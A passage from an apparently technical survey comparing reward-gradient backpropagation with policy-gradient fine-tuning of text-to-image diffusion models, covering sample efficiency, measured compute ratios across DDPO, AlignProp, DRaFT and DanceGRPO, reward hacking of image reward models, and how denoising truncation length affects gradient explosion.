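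In each of 16,383 irrelevant directions, the random error is about as large as the whole signal. Averaging over $N$ images divides the variance by $N$, and the cosine of the angle between the averaged estimate and $g$ is approximately

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d+1)/N}}$$

| Images scored | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 |
| 16,384 | 0.71 |
| 65,536 | 0.89 |

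DDPO generates 256 images per round. In this example, its estimate would be 83 degrees away from the true gradient, so an update would raise the score 12% as much as an exact update of the same length. Eight such updates, using about 2,000 images, would match one update computed from a single image by reward backpropagation. Smaller batches would achieve the same increase with fewer images but more random movement.

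If the baseline is off by one standard deviation of the score, the variance of the gradient estimate roughly doubles. This is another reason for DDPO to keep a separate average for each prompt, and for newer methods to compare several images generated from the same prompt.

Real training runs show the same imbalance. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) write that only a small fraction of a typical Flow-GRPO update improves the reward. The rest pushes the model in random directions, which limits progress per update and slowly damages the images. In their long runs, Flow-GRPO began to introduce artifacts.

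Updates with a cosine of 0.12 still make progress, because their useful parts point the same way and their random parts tend to cancel. If $g$ stayed constant for 50,000 images, or about 195 rounds, the total movement would have a cosine of 0.87 with $g$.

### Why the practical gap is smaller

The linear example suggests that a policy gradient would need thousands of images for every one that reward backpropagation uses. Measured ratios are smaller, from about 20 to a few hundred. This is partly because training adjusts weights, each of which affects many positions, prompts and denoising steps, rather than adjusting the 16,384 numbers of a latent one by one.

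If the weights can move the latent in only $k$ independent directions, all equally easily, and $g$ lies within their span, the derivation above holds with $k$ in place of $d$. With $k = 100$, the estimate from 256 images has a cosine of 0.85 instead of 0.12. A change such as warmer colours or a softer background involves few independent directions, because the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. Sharing weights helps less if much of $g$ lies outside the directions they can reach, because that part of $g$ only adds noise to the scores.

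Sharing corrections across prompts matters just as much. A batch of 256 images spread over 45 animal prompts averages fewer than six images per prompt, far too few to estimate a separate correction for each animal. But most of what DDPO learns about one animal evidently applies to others. In a comparison by Prabhudesai and colleagues, it raised the aesthetic score by 1.45 points on the animals used in training and by 1.18 points on animals it had never trained on.

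All denoising steps use the same weights, so in a 50-step path one score provides a training signal for 50 uses of the network, and the useful parts of that signal add up. If each step needed its own correction, having many steps would make the problem worse. The path contains 819,200 random numbers, so 256 images would then give a cosine of only 0.02. DDPO-IS also reuses each batch for several updates, which saves sampling time.

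The reward gradient is less precise in practice than in the example. A real reward model isn't linear, so the gradient differs from image to image and is only reliable for small changes. The optimizer therefore has to take many small steps and average over prompts and starting noise. DRaFT-LV's advantage over DRaFT-1 shows that this variation matters, because re-noised copies of an image wouldn't help if one image gave the exact gradient.

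### Measured gaps

Clark and colleagues report the largest gap, a factor of more than 200 for the aesthetic score on the 45 animal prompts. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. If that factor is counted in generated images, it would mean reaching 7.4 with fewer than 250 images, or in about 60 updates of four images each. The comparison uses corrected DDPO results, which DDPO's developers supplied after re-running the experiment, because the aesthetic reward in the original DDPO paper had a bug. However, the two systems were tuned separately and used different batch sizes, guidance strengths and samplers, so the factor of 200 does not isolate the effect of the gradient.

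Prabhudesai and colleagues ran AlignProp and DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four A100 GPUs and the same batch size. With HPSv2 as the reward, AlignProp reached an average score of 2.8 (28 on the scale used above) in 48 minutes. DDPO took about 23 hours, or 29 times as long. They also report that DDPO needed 25 times as much data.

The target in that comparison was low. The base model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts, and after 100 epochs AlignProp had reached 3.30 and DDPO 2.87. With the aesthetic reward, scores on training prompts rose over 100 epochs from 5.73 to 8.94 for AlignProp and to 7.18 for DDPO, so AlignProp gained more than twice as much. The time ratio at one score is therefore a poor guide to the ratio at a higher score, which DDPO may reach much later or never. The HPSv2 run also used 2,400 prompts, so some of DDPO's slowness may come from its trouble with large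 prompt sets rather than from the policy gradient itself.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three established methods for training FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter flow-matching model, on HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. The reward-gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT-LV, took 16 and 24 GPU-hours on Nvidia H20 chips, while the policy-gradient method, DanceGRPO, took 480. The final scores were almost the same, at 29.8 for ReFL, 29.6 for DRaFT-LV and 29.7 for DanceGRPO, compared with 28.9 for the base model. DanceGRPO therefore used 20 to 30 times as much computation for about the same increase. However, Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV but used the official DanceGRPO settings, and nothing indicates that each method stopped as soon as it reached its final score.

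| Comparison | Base model and reward | Reward backpropagation | Policy gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, LAION aesthetic score of 7.4 | under 250 images, implied by the reported ratio | 50,000 reward queries (DDPO) | over 200 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 score of 28 | 48 minutes (AlignProp) | about 23 hours (DDPO) | about 29 |
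| Shen and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 score of about 29.7 | 16 GPU-hours (ReFL), 24 (DRaFT-LV) | 480 GPU-hours (DanceGRPO) | 20 to 30 |

The ratios in time and GPU-hours are more useful when the reward model takes little computation to run, because generating the images takes most of the computation. If each score takes a lot of computation, the number of reward queries matters more. None of the ratios measures whether the faster method gives worse images at the same score.

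Reward backpropagation remains fast on current models, even when training raises the score much further. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv2.1 for 250 updates with 64 images each. On 400 test prompts, ReFL raised the score from 28.8 to 38.7, and DRaFT-LV raised it to 38.2. Each run used 16,000 images, about a third of the number DDPO needed to reach 7.4 on the aesthetic score. On FLUX.1-dev, 300 updates with ReFL raised the score from 30.2 to 39.3. These increases are about ten times as large as those in the comparison by Shen and colleagues. The experiments did not include a policy-gradient method, so the speeds of the two approaches can't be compared at these higher scores.

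### How newer policy gradients save computation

Most of the 2023 comparisons used DDPO, and the 2025 one used DanceGRPO. Policy-gradient methods have since become several times more efficient, partly because their estimates are less noisy and sampling takes less compute.

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) puts reward backpropagation and policy-gradient fine-tuning into one mathematical framework. At each denoising step, both estimate how the expected final reward changes with the current latent. The variance of a score-based estimate is proportional to $1/K_t$, where $K_t$ is the number of separate continuations the method samples from the same latent at step $t$. The estimate is much noisier at some steps than at others, so sampling the same number of continuations at every step wastes computation.

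In one redesign, Lee and colleagues sampled more continuations at the early steps, which determine the image's layout. The reward was GenEval, which checks whether the image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with an estimated one-fifth of the training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, an earlier policy-gradient method. The estimate relies on a published curve for TempFlow-GRPO, as Lee and colleagues did not re-run that method.

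A different change removes the need for a noisy sampler. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, estimate the probability of a finished image without using the path that led to it. They add noise to the image, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and measure how well the network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$ that leads from image to noise:

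$$\log p_\theta(x_0) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w(t)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - v\rVert^2\right] + \text{constant}$$

The expression on the right, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), is the pretraining loss with a minus sign and a weight $w(t)$ for each noise level. An update raises the probability of a high-scoring image by training the network to denoise it better, and lowers the probability of a low-scoring image by training the network to denoise it worse.

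Since only the finished image matters, sampling can be deterministic and needs 10 steps instead of about 40. Choi and colleagues also switched off classifier-free guidance, which halves the number of network calls. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from a GenEval score of 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours. The starting score is low because guidance was off; with it, the base model scores 0.63. Flow-GRPO needed 4.6 times as much computation to reach 0.95, and DiffusionNFT, which also uses only scores, needed twice as much.

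Most of the speedup came from using less compute to generate each image. When Choi and colleagues kept the noisy sampler and changed only the probability estimate, training was 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. Switching to a deterministic sampler raised this to nearly 4.7 times, although the number of training prompts needed stayed about the same. The deterministic sampler requires the new estimate because the path-based formula does not work with it. The choice of policy-gradient objective made little difference, and removing DDPO-style clipping did not make the results worse.

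In Flow-GRPO, the final score depends on the random noise from every step, so it is weak evidence about the noise at any one step. In the linear example, where 50 steps contribute equally to the score, the update to a given step points in a direction that lowers the reward about 45% of the time. McAllister and colleagues, whose work addresses this noise in the updates, also put the share of harmful updates at close to half.

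An alternative method generates two images from the same starting noise, with slightly different noise added along the way. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the finished images and $\Delta R$ the difference between their scores. The method trains every step on both paths to move in the direction $\Delta R\,\Delta x$, which always points from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one. This approximates the reward gradient without differentiating the reward model. It assumes that changing a half-denoised latent changes the finished image in a similar way, which is plausible for diffusion models but not guaranteed. In the experiments, the method converged faster than Flow-GRPO and reached higher rewards. It was also efficient enough to learn directly from people comparing the current model's images.

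*Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method learned faster than Flow-GRPO in a 50-step comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both methods used HPSv3 as the reward and the same LoRA set-up.

These papers measure their gains against older policy-gradient methods, so it is uncertain how much of the original gap remains. If a fivefold saving carried over to the FLUX.1-dev comparison, DanceGRPO would need 96 GPU-hours instead of 480, still four to six times as many as DRaFT-LV or ReFL. This rough extrapolation from a different reward and base model suggests that reward backpropagation is still faster when a good reward gradient is available, but by smaller factors than those reported in 2023.

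### When the reward gradient loses its advantage

Many rewards have no useful gradient. In GenEval, for example, a tiny change to the pixels almost never changes how many objects a detector counts, so the score's derivative is zero nearly everywhere. A policy gradient can still use the score because its average over many random images changes smoothly with the weights. The same applies to a program that checks whether an image contains the right text, and to people choosing between images. Outside image generation, Uehara and colleagues give examples such as a molecule's docking score, which estimates how well the molecule binds to a protein and often comes from software that provides no derivatives.

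Some rewards have a differentiable substitute. To replace DDPO's file-size reward, Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression and rewarded images that changed little when compressed by a fixed factor of four. Prabhudesai and colleagues instead trained a CLIP model to predict the compression reward. For rewards that depend on whether an object is present, both groups used an object detector's confidence scores, which are differentiable, instead of a yes-or-no decision. Each substitute changes the objective slightly, and a learned one adds errors that fine-tuning can exploit.

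A reward gradient that takes little compute can be biased, even when the reward is differentiable. Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional problem with a known exact answer. At noisy early steps, they compared a score-based estimate from complete samples with a reward gradient evaluated on a one-step guess at the clean image, similar to ReFL's. The reward gradient had a large bias that extra samples could not remove, while the score-based estimate was unbiased but needed many more samples. A policy gradient can therefore be the better choice for rewards that depend on the early steps, such as GenEval, if there is enough computation to average out its noise.

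Finally, a reward gradient can vary so much between images that it is no better than a policy gradient. In the linear example, a score-function estimate from one image is typically about 128 times as long as the true gradient, and almost all of it is noise. Reward gradients would lose their advantage if they varied about that much, which is unlikely over one denoising step but possible over many. If each step lengthened the gradient by 10% for some images and not for others, some gradients would be 117 times as long as others after 50 steps. This may be why Clark and colleagues found that backpropagating through more than about ten steps made training on the aesthetic score less efficient.

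## Why reward gradients reach adversarial directions sooner

An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a neural network misjudge it but don't matter to people. The usual way to make one is to follow the derivative of the network's output with respect to the image. Reward backpropagation uses the same kind of derivative to update the weights of an image generator. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) therefore describes reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack on the reward model.

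A reward model has adversarial directions, which are changes to an image that raise its score without making it better to people. These directions can explain reward hacking under either method, since both optimize the same reward model. They explain why hacking happens sooner with reward gradients only if reward gradients are more sensitive to them than policy gradients are.

### Many tiny slopes

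An adversarial direction can be steep even if no single pixel matters much. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values. Suppose that each runs from 0 to 1 and that the score's slope is 0.001 per value, upwards for some and downwards for others. Changing one value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, changes the score by about 0.000004. Changing every value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score gives

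$$786{,}432 \times 0.001 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 3.1$$

A change of the same size with random signs mostly cancels out. Its typical effect is

$$\sqrt{786{,}432} \times 0.001 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 0.0035$$

The aligned change is 887 times as effective as a typical random change, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values. The chance that a random change achieves even 1% of the aligned gain is less than one in a billion billion. A single backward pass gives the sign of every slope. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on classifiers, uses these signs to make the aligned change.

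Policy-gradient fine-tuning will never draw the aligned image by luck, but averaging over many samples still moves it towards that image, as in the earlier linear example, though much more slowly than following the true gradient. With 256 random changes in this example, a policy-gradient estimate has a cosine of about 0.018 with the true gradient. A step along that estimate, of the same length as each random change, would raise the score by about 0.056, more than five times the gain from the best of the 256 samples.

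If the reward is linear, the many tiny slopes explain only a difference in speed, because both methods follow useful and adversarial slopes in the same proportion on average. Reward gradients can be worse at a given score only if something makes the policy gradient less sensitive to the adversarial slopes in particular.

### Attacks with and without the gradient

Research on image-quality metrics has measured the gap. These metrics are networks that rate an image without a prompt, as the LAION aesthetic predictor does. A white-box attacker can compute the metric's gradient, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and read the scores. A policy gradient also gets only scores from a reward model.

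Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models*, first tried plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, or about 38 of the 255 brightness levels. The noise made a classifier mislabel the image in 92.6% of 500 trials, but it changed the score from the quality metric HyperIQA by only 2.09 points out of 100 on average. An attacker can fool a classifier by pushing an image across the nearest decision boundary, whereas a large change in a continuous score requires many small effects that all move the score in the same direction.

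A guided search does much better. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began with random changes of +3/255 or −3/255 to an image. At each step, they overwrote a few randomly placed squares of this pattern with new values, queried the metric and kept the new pattern if the score had moved in the intended direction. The squares shrank as the search went on. After 10,000 queries per image, the scores had moved by 18% to 49% of the largest possible shift, depending on the metric and the dataset. For one of the four metrics, the effect was still growing when the queries ran out.

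| Change to the image | Queries per image | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 38/255 (Yang and colleagues) | no search | average shift of 2.09 on a 100-point scale |
| Searched, up to 1/255 per value (Ran and colleagues) | 10,000 | 7% to 19% of the largest possible shift |
| Searched, up to 2/255 per value (Ran and colleagues) | 10,000 | 12% to 36% |
| Searched, up to 3/255 per value (Ran and colleagues) | 10,000 | 18% to 49% |
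| Searched, below a predicted threshold of visibility (Yang and colleagues) | up to 8,000 | rank correlation with human ratings falls from 0.95 to 0.40 for one metric |

*SEGA* (2025) similarly reports that query-based attacks need nearly 10,000 queries to produce one adversarial example. *Vulnerabilities in Video Quality Assessment Models* (2023) notes that most black-box attacks need more queries at higher resolutions, which is expected if the attacker has to estimate more slopes. A white-box attacker gets all the slopes from one backward pass and usually repeats this a number of times. These studies show a large gap but give no exact ratio, because they don't compare white-box and black-box attacks at equal strength.

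DDPO's 50,000 reward queries on 45 animal prompts average about 1,100 per prompt. This is well below what a black-box attack uses on a single image, so a run of that length is unlikely to find a separate adversarial pattern for each image. It could still find one pattern that works on all of them, because every query would then provide evidence about the same pattern.

### From one image to a generator's weights

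Fine-tuning has less freedom than an attacker who can edit each pixel. Stable Diffusion's decoder produces 786,432 pixel values from a latent of 16,384 numbers, so small changes to the latent can produce only a small fraction of possible pixel patterns. If the reward's slopes with respect to the latent numbers were all equal, an aligned change would be 128 times as effective as a random one, compared with 887 times for pixels. Training also changes weights that all images share, so the updates from a pattern that raises one image's score and lowers another's tend to cancel.

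Some adversarial patterns work across many images. Yang and colleagues compared their attack with an older method that adds the same perturbation to every image. When they applied a perturbation designed for a different quality metric to HyperIQA, its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.98 to 0.87 on one dataset. The perturbation had an amplitude of 0.024, about six brightness levels. A generator could learn a fixed pattern like this.

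Clark and colleagues used reward backpropagation to fool ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They used DRaFT to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "mouse" until ResNet-50 classified the generated mice as cats. The reward was the negative cross-entropy for the class "cat", which increases with the probability that the classifier assigns to "cat". The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures, and prompts for bears and dogs gave similar results. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's known tendency to rely on texture more than shape.

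The cat texture is plainly visible, unlike the pixel-level pattern in the example above. The generator could already draw it, since the base model can make pictures of cats. Reward hacking through shared weights may therefore look more like a texture or style that the reward model overvalues than like invisible noise. A policy gradient could also find such a texture if the amount of it varied by chance across the sampled images. Clark and colleagues did not run this experiment with a policy gradient.

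### How sampler noise smooths the reward

A second explanation is that policy gradients respond to the reward's average over a region, while a reward gradient is the slope at one point. Suppose that a reward contains a fine ripple, $\sin(kx)$, where a larger $k$ means a shorter wavelength. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sin(k(x + sz))\right] = e^{-k^2 s^2/2}\,\sin(kx)$$

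The noise leaves 61% of the ripple at $ks = 1$, 14% at $ks = 2$, and about 1% at $ks = 3$. It therefore removes almost all of any ripple whose wavelength is less than about twice the noise's standard deviation.

Such ripples can dominate the gradient even if they hardly affect the score. Take

$$r(x) = x + 0.05\sin(100x)$$

where $x$ itself is the true quality. The score is never wrong by more than 0.05, but its slope swings between −4 and 6. At many points, the gradient is far too steep or points the wrong way. With noise of standard deviation 0.03, $ks = 3$ and the slope of the averaged reward stays between 0.94 and 1.06.

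However, the smoothing comes from the sampler, not the policy-gradient estimator. If reward backpropagation uses the same noisy sampler, it measures the slope at many random points, and the average of those slopes is the slope of the smoothed reward. Individual gradients still vary a lot, but small updates average out the variation. Even DDIM provides some averaging, because each image starts from different noise.

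Noise also does not flatten long slopes. The reward in the pixel example is linear and has no ripples, so adding noise does not change its average slope. The results of Ran and colleagues suggest that real quality metrics have adversarial slopes that extend at least a few brightness levels. When they allowed changes of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, the effect of the search grew almost in proportion. For one metric, it rose from 11% to 22% to 30% of the largest possible shift. The effect of very fine ripples would have stopped growing at smaller changes.

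Most of the sampler's noise never reaches the reward model, because the network removes much of the noise from each step in the steps that follow. Early noise therefore mainly determines which picture appears and does not leave static on it. Only noise from the last few steps can directly blur fine patterns, and the usual schedules add little there. Clark and colleagues got similar results from DRaFT with DDIM and with ancestral sampling. They did not compare when reward hacking began with each sampler, but the similar results don't support the idea that sampler noise alone offers much protection.

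### Images the model has never drawn

Policy-gradient fine-tuning uses images that the current model generates, whereas a reward gradient can point towards images that the model would almost never generate. In the pixel example, suppose sampling adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each value. The aligned image is then 887 standard deviations from the average image along the adversarial direction, while the furthest of 10,000 samples would be about four standard deviations away in that direction.

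This apparently strong protection conflicts with the earlier result that the two gradients agree on average. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025), which uses a policy gradient to train a diffusion model that needs fewer denoising steps, makes the same point about its own choice of method.

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) similarly concludes that Flow-GRPO's update estimates the reward-backpropagation gradient, but with higher variance. Its analysis draws several possible next latents from one noisy latent and completes each image without further noise. Weighting the random part of each draw by the image's normalized score estimates how the final reward changes with the latent. Unlike ReFL, Flow-GRPO scores properly completed images.

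If two methods have the same average gradient at the same weights, one can't generally favour images the model already draws more than the other does. A policy gradient can also reach the distant image in stages, because each update centres the model's samples on a slightly different image and the next update starts from there. If each update moved the average by a tenth of a standard deviation along the adversarial direction, the model would reach the image after about 8,900 updates.

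So any protection that policy-gradient fine-tuning offers against reward hacking must come from sampler noise, clipping, a KL penalty or the limited number of samples. Reward backpropagation can also use a noisy sampler, smaller steps and a penalty, so the difference must come from the limited number of samples, whose effect depends on how images vary.

### Leaving the data manifold

Images from a good diffusion model, like natural images, lie in a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, often called the data manifold, and most directions lead out of it. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan et al., 2024) studies what reward gradients do in a simple version of this situation. Its results concern guidance, which pushes each denoising step towards a higher reward without changing the network's weights, but part of the analysis also applies to fine-tuning.

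Guo and colleagues assume that all real data lies in a flat subspace of much lower dimension than the full space. Suppose the reward is $r(x) = g \cdot x$, with a gradient $g$ perpendicular to the subspace. All real images then score the same, so all of the gradient is adversarial. Adding $g$ directly to the denoising steps moves the average image out of the subspace in the direction of $g$. The denoiser keeps pulling images back, but Guo and colleagues prove that the displacement remains at least 0.08 times the guidance strength under their noise schedule.

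The result changes if one scores the predicted clean image and differentiates through the denoiser. An ideal denoiser's prediction always lies in the subspace and depends only on the part of its input that lies there:

$$\hat{x}_0 = V f(V^{\top} x_t)$$

The function $f$ depends on the data and the noise level. With $F$ as its matrix of derivatives, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}(g \cdot \hat{x}_0) = V F^{\top} V^{\top} g$$

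Whatever $g$ is, the result is a combination of the columns of $V$, so it stays in the subspace. If $g$ is orthogonal to the subspace, $V^{\top}g$ is zero and the denoiser filters out the adversarial gradient completely.

In fine-tuning, this filter applies only to the part of the gradient that passes through later denoising steps. At the last step, the weights affect the final latent directly, so the gradient from that step, which is the only part DRaFT-1 uses, is unfiltered. Training on the reward gradient can therefore push the model's outputs outside the subspace if the score is higher there.

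A policy gradient may not respond to this part at all. The original DDPM sampler adds no noise at its final step, so an ideal base model's images all lie in the subspace. In the example, they all get the same score, so every normalized reward is zero and so is the policy gradient. DRaFT-1 would start to move images out of the subspace at the first update. The two average gradients differ because they are equal only if every step the reward gradient passes through adds noise.

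Adding a little noise to the last step restores the agreement on average, but it may take a great many images to see the effect. Suppose that scores differ between images by about 0.5 for ordinary reasons, such as composition, and that the last-step noise moves the score along the adversarial direction by about 0.005. The number of images needed before the adversarial slope stands out from the other variation is roughly

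$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.005}\right)^2 = 10{,}000$$

Halving the noise would quadruple this number. Policy-gradient fine-tuning would pick up the effect of composition much sooner, because composition accounts for most of the variation in the scores. The reward gradient includes the slopes in both directions from the first image onward.

This is the best theoretical reason to expect reward gradients to cause more reward hacking at the same score, not just to reach that score faster. On this argument, a policy gradient learns first about the ways in which the model's images already vary, which don't include adversarial directions outside the manifold. This would also explain why ancestral sampling made little difference to DRaFT, if Clark and colleagues used the common version without noise at the last step. However, the argument is an inference from a simplified model, and even if it holds, policy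 gradients can still exploit reward model flaws that affect ordinary images, such as a preference for a certain painting style.

Guo and colleagues also found limits to the filter in simulations with 16-dimensional data in a 64-dimensional space. Gradients taken through the denoiser kept samples much closer to the subspace than direct gradients did. But samples drifted further out when the network also trained on its own outputs, because the denoiser was then working on data unlike its original training data. They also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a reward network whose last layer had random weights. Guidance through the denoiser raised this meaningless score, and the pictures changed from realistic scenes to abstract, stylized ones.

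### Small slopes and the optimizer

The optimizer may add to the difference. Clark and colleagues used AdamW, which divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the gradient estimates are precise and steady, every weight moves at about the same speed, even if its slope is small. If noise dominates the estimates and is about equally strong for every weight, each weight moves at a speed proportional to its slope.

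If one weight has a slope of 1 and another has a slope of 0.01, AdamW moves both by about the same amount when gradients are precise. When gradients are very noisy, it moves the first 100 times as far, apart from random movement. Precise gradients therefore let many small slopes add up, much as the sign step does in the pixel example. This would favour adversarial directions if they depend on many weights with small slopes, which is plausible but unproven.

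Reward gradients from a batch of four images are also noisy, so the contrast is smaller in real training. The explanation can be tested by training a policy gradient with much larger batches, which should weaken its protection by making its estimates more precise. If hacking then began at a lower score than before, noise would have been part of the protection.

### Reward hacking without a reward gradient

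Policy-gradient runs show that reward hacking doesn't require a reward gradient. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used Flow-GRPO to train a model on a text-recognition reward, which checks whether the requested words appear in the picture. When prompted for a storefront with a name on it, the model produced noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds. The reward doesn't measure the rest of the picture, so training could degrade everything except the lettering without searching for subtle adversarial patterns.

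He and colleagues also tested which images need a KL penalty. They compared each image's rank under the training reward with its average rank under two other reward models, and treated the image as suspicious if its training-reward rank was unusually high. Penalizing only the most suspicious images, about 10% of each batch, was enough to prevent reward hacking. The model was evidently already generating some images whose scores were too high, so learning only from its own images does not protect against reward-model flaws that appear in ordinary samples.

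In ReDiF, the reward measures how similar an image is to the output of a slower teacher model, according to networks such as CLIP. The score kept rising after image quality had stopped improving, so Tighkhorshid and colleagues used a separate quality measure to choose the length of training. They point out that the reward is unaffected by changes that the comparison networks don't detect, and that the model drifts in those directions once the score stops improving in others. A reward gradient has no component along a direction that doesn't affect the reward, but the random part of a policy-gradient update does, so policy gradients may do some damage of their own.

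Shen and colleagues report that on FLUX.1-dev, methods that use the reward gradient changed the images noticeably within 30 training steps, while a policy gradient needed more than 100. They add that such policy gradients often need a KL penalty to prevent over-optimization. This implies that the policy-gradient estimator alone is often not enough to prevent it.

### Reward sharpness during training

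Kim and Sim provide the most direct evidence that reward backpropagation moves images into adversarial regions. They define reward sharpness as the average drop in score under the worst small change to an image:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x) - \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert < \rho} r(x + \delta)\,\right]$$

Here $\rho$ limits the total size of the change $\delta$. Finding the exact minimum would require a search, so Kim and Sim take one step of length $\rho$ against the reward gradient and measure how far the score falls. For a small $\rho$, the drop is approximately $\rho\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert$, so sharpness is essentially the steepness of the reward at the image. In the pixel example, the gradient has length 0.89, so a step of length 0.01 would lower the score by about 0.009.

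They hypothesize that a reward model is most reliable where its score changes gently and departs from human preference where its score changes steeply. To test this, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT-K on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness, which is how steep the reward is around the generated images. PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training, served as substitutes for human judgement. Both tended to be lower when sharpness was higher, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward.

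The correlations fit the adversarial account, but they are weak evidence of a cause. All of these quantities change during training, and any two that drift steadily will correlate even if neither affects the other. Kim and Sim also report that they chose a one-step version of sharpness because it correlated best with performance on the held-out rewards, so the reported correlations may somewhat overstate the relationship. Their finding that training on a less steep version of the reward raises held-out scores is better evidence because it comes from changing the sharpness, not just observing it.

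The held-out rewards are informative because adversarial gains tend to be specific to one network. When Ran and colleagues attacked one quality metric and scored the resulting images with another, the second score moved by only 2% to 11% of the largest possible shift. But similar networks share more weaknesses. Yang and colleagues found that an attack designed on a stand-in network worked unusually well against a metric with a similar network. HPSv2 and PickScore both use CLIP ViT-H, so PickScore may miss some of the hacking in a run trained on HPSv2. ImageReward uses a different network, so it is a more independent check in that respect.

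Kim and Sim tested their approach on DRaFT, AlignProp, ReFL and DRTune, which all use reward gradients, and left policy gradients to future work. Their results therefore link steep regions of the reward to poorer images within reward backpropagation, but can't show that a policy gradient avoids those regions. A direct test would be to measure sharpness in a DDPO run that reached the same HPSv2 score as a reward-gradient run. If the reward were just as steep around DDPO's images, reward gradients would have reached the same regions sooner, and the adversarial account would explain hacking in general but not why the methods differ.

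## Choosing how many denoising steps to backpropagate through

Methods that use the same reward gradient can collapse at very different times. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through all 50 denoising steps, their model was producing the same image for every prompt within two training epochs. With a random truncation length, AlignProp trained for 100 epochs on HPSv2 and ended with a high score. In the same paper, ReFL, which differentiates a single network call, looked over-optimized after 14 updates. Clark and colleagues ran DRaFT for 10,000 updates with truncation lengths from 1 to 50. How soon a model collapses therefore depends on the truncation length K and the optimizer settings, as well as on access to the reward gradient.

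### Opposite results on HPSv2

The AlignProp and DRaFT papers both measured the effect of K with HPSv2 as the reward. They report scores on different scales (3.30 and 0.3500, for example), so the table converts them to the scale used above.

| Steps in the gradient | AlignProp, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DRaFT, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| K = 1 | 29.1 | 34.7 |
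| K = 5 | – | 35.0 |
| K = 10 | 31.4 | 34.3 |
| K = 30 | – | 31.2 |
| K = 50 | collapsed, no score given | 30.3 |
| K random, 0 to 50 | 33.0 | – |

In the AlignProp runs, backpropagating through K = 10 denoising steps scored higher than K = 1, and a random K scored highest, but a fixed K of 50 led to collapse. In the DRaFT runs, the score peaked at K = 5 and fell steadily as K increased further. The only finding common to both papers is that backpropagating through all 50 steps every time works badly.

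K can't be the whole explanation, because the scores in the K = 1 row are 5.6 points apart even though the reward is the same and the base models are closely related. AlignProp's best result is also lower than DRaFT's results at K = 1, 5 and 10.

### Why a long chain of steps makes gradients explode

At each DDIM step, the next latent depends on the current one both directly and through the network. Its matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian, is

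$$J_t = \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t} = a_t I + b_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where the noise schedule fixes the numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$. The factor $\partial x_0/\partial x_{t-1}$ in the earlier formula for the reward gradient is the product of these Jacobians over all the later steps:

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}} = J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}$$

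The longest product has four factors when K = 5 and 49 when K = 50. If each factor lengthens the gradient by 20%, four factors double its length and 49 multiply it by about 7,600. Small differences between images compound in the same way, so some images' gradients can be more than 100 times as long as others.

The product of derivatives across denoising steps can be large even when computed exactly, because a deterministic sampler has to turn a continuous range of starting noise into distinct pictures, such as a dog facing left or a dog facing right. Near the border between two pictures, a tiny change in the noise can switch the result, so the true derivative there is very large. That derivative is useless for training because it describes only a very small neighbourhood.

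Clark and colleagues measured the gradient norm, or overall length, and found that it increases with K. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the norm rises rapidly from about K = 15. AlignProp chooses K at random, and K is 15 or more in about 70% of updates, so random truncation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

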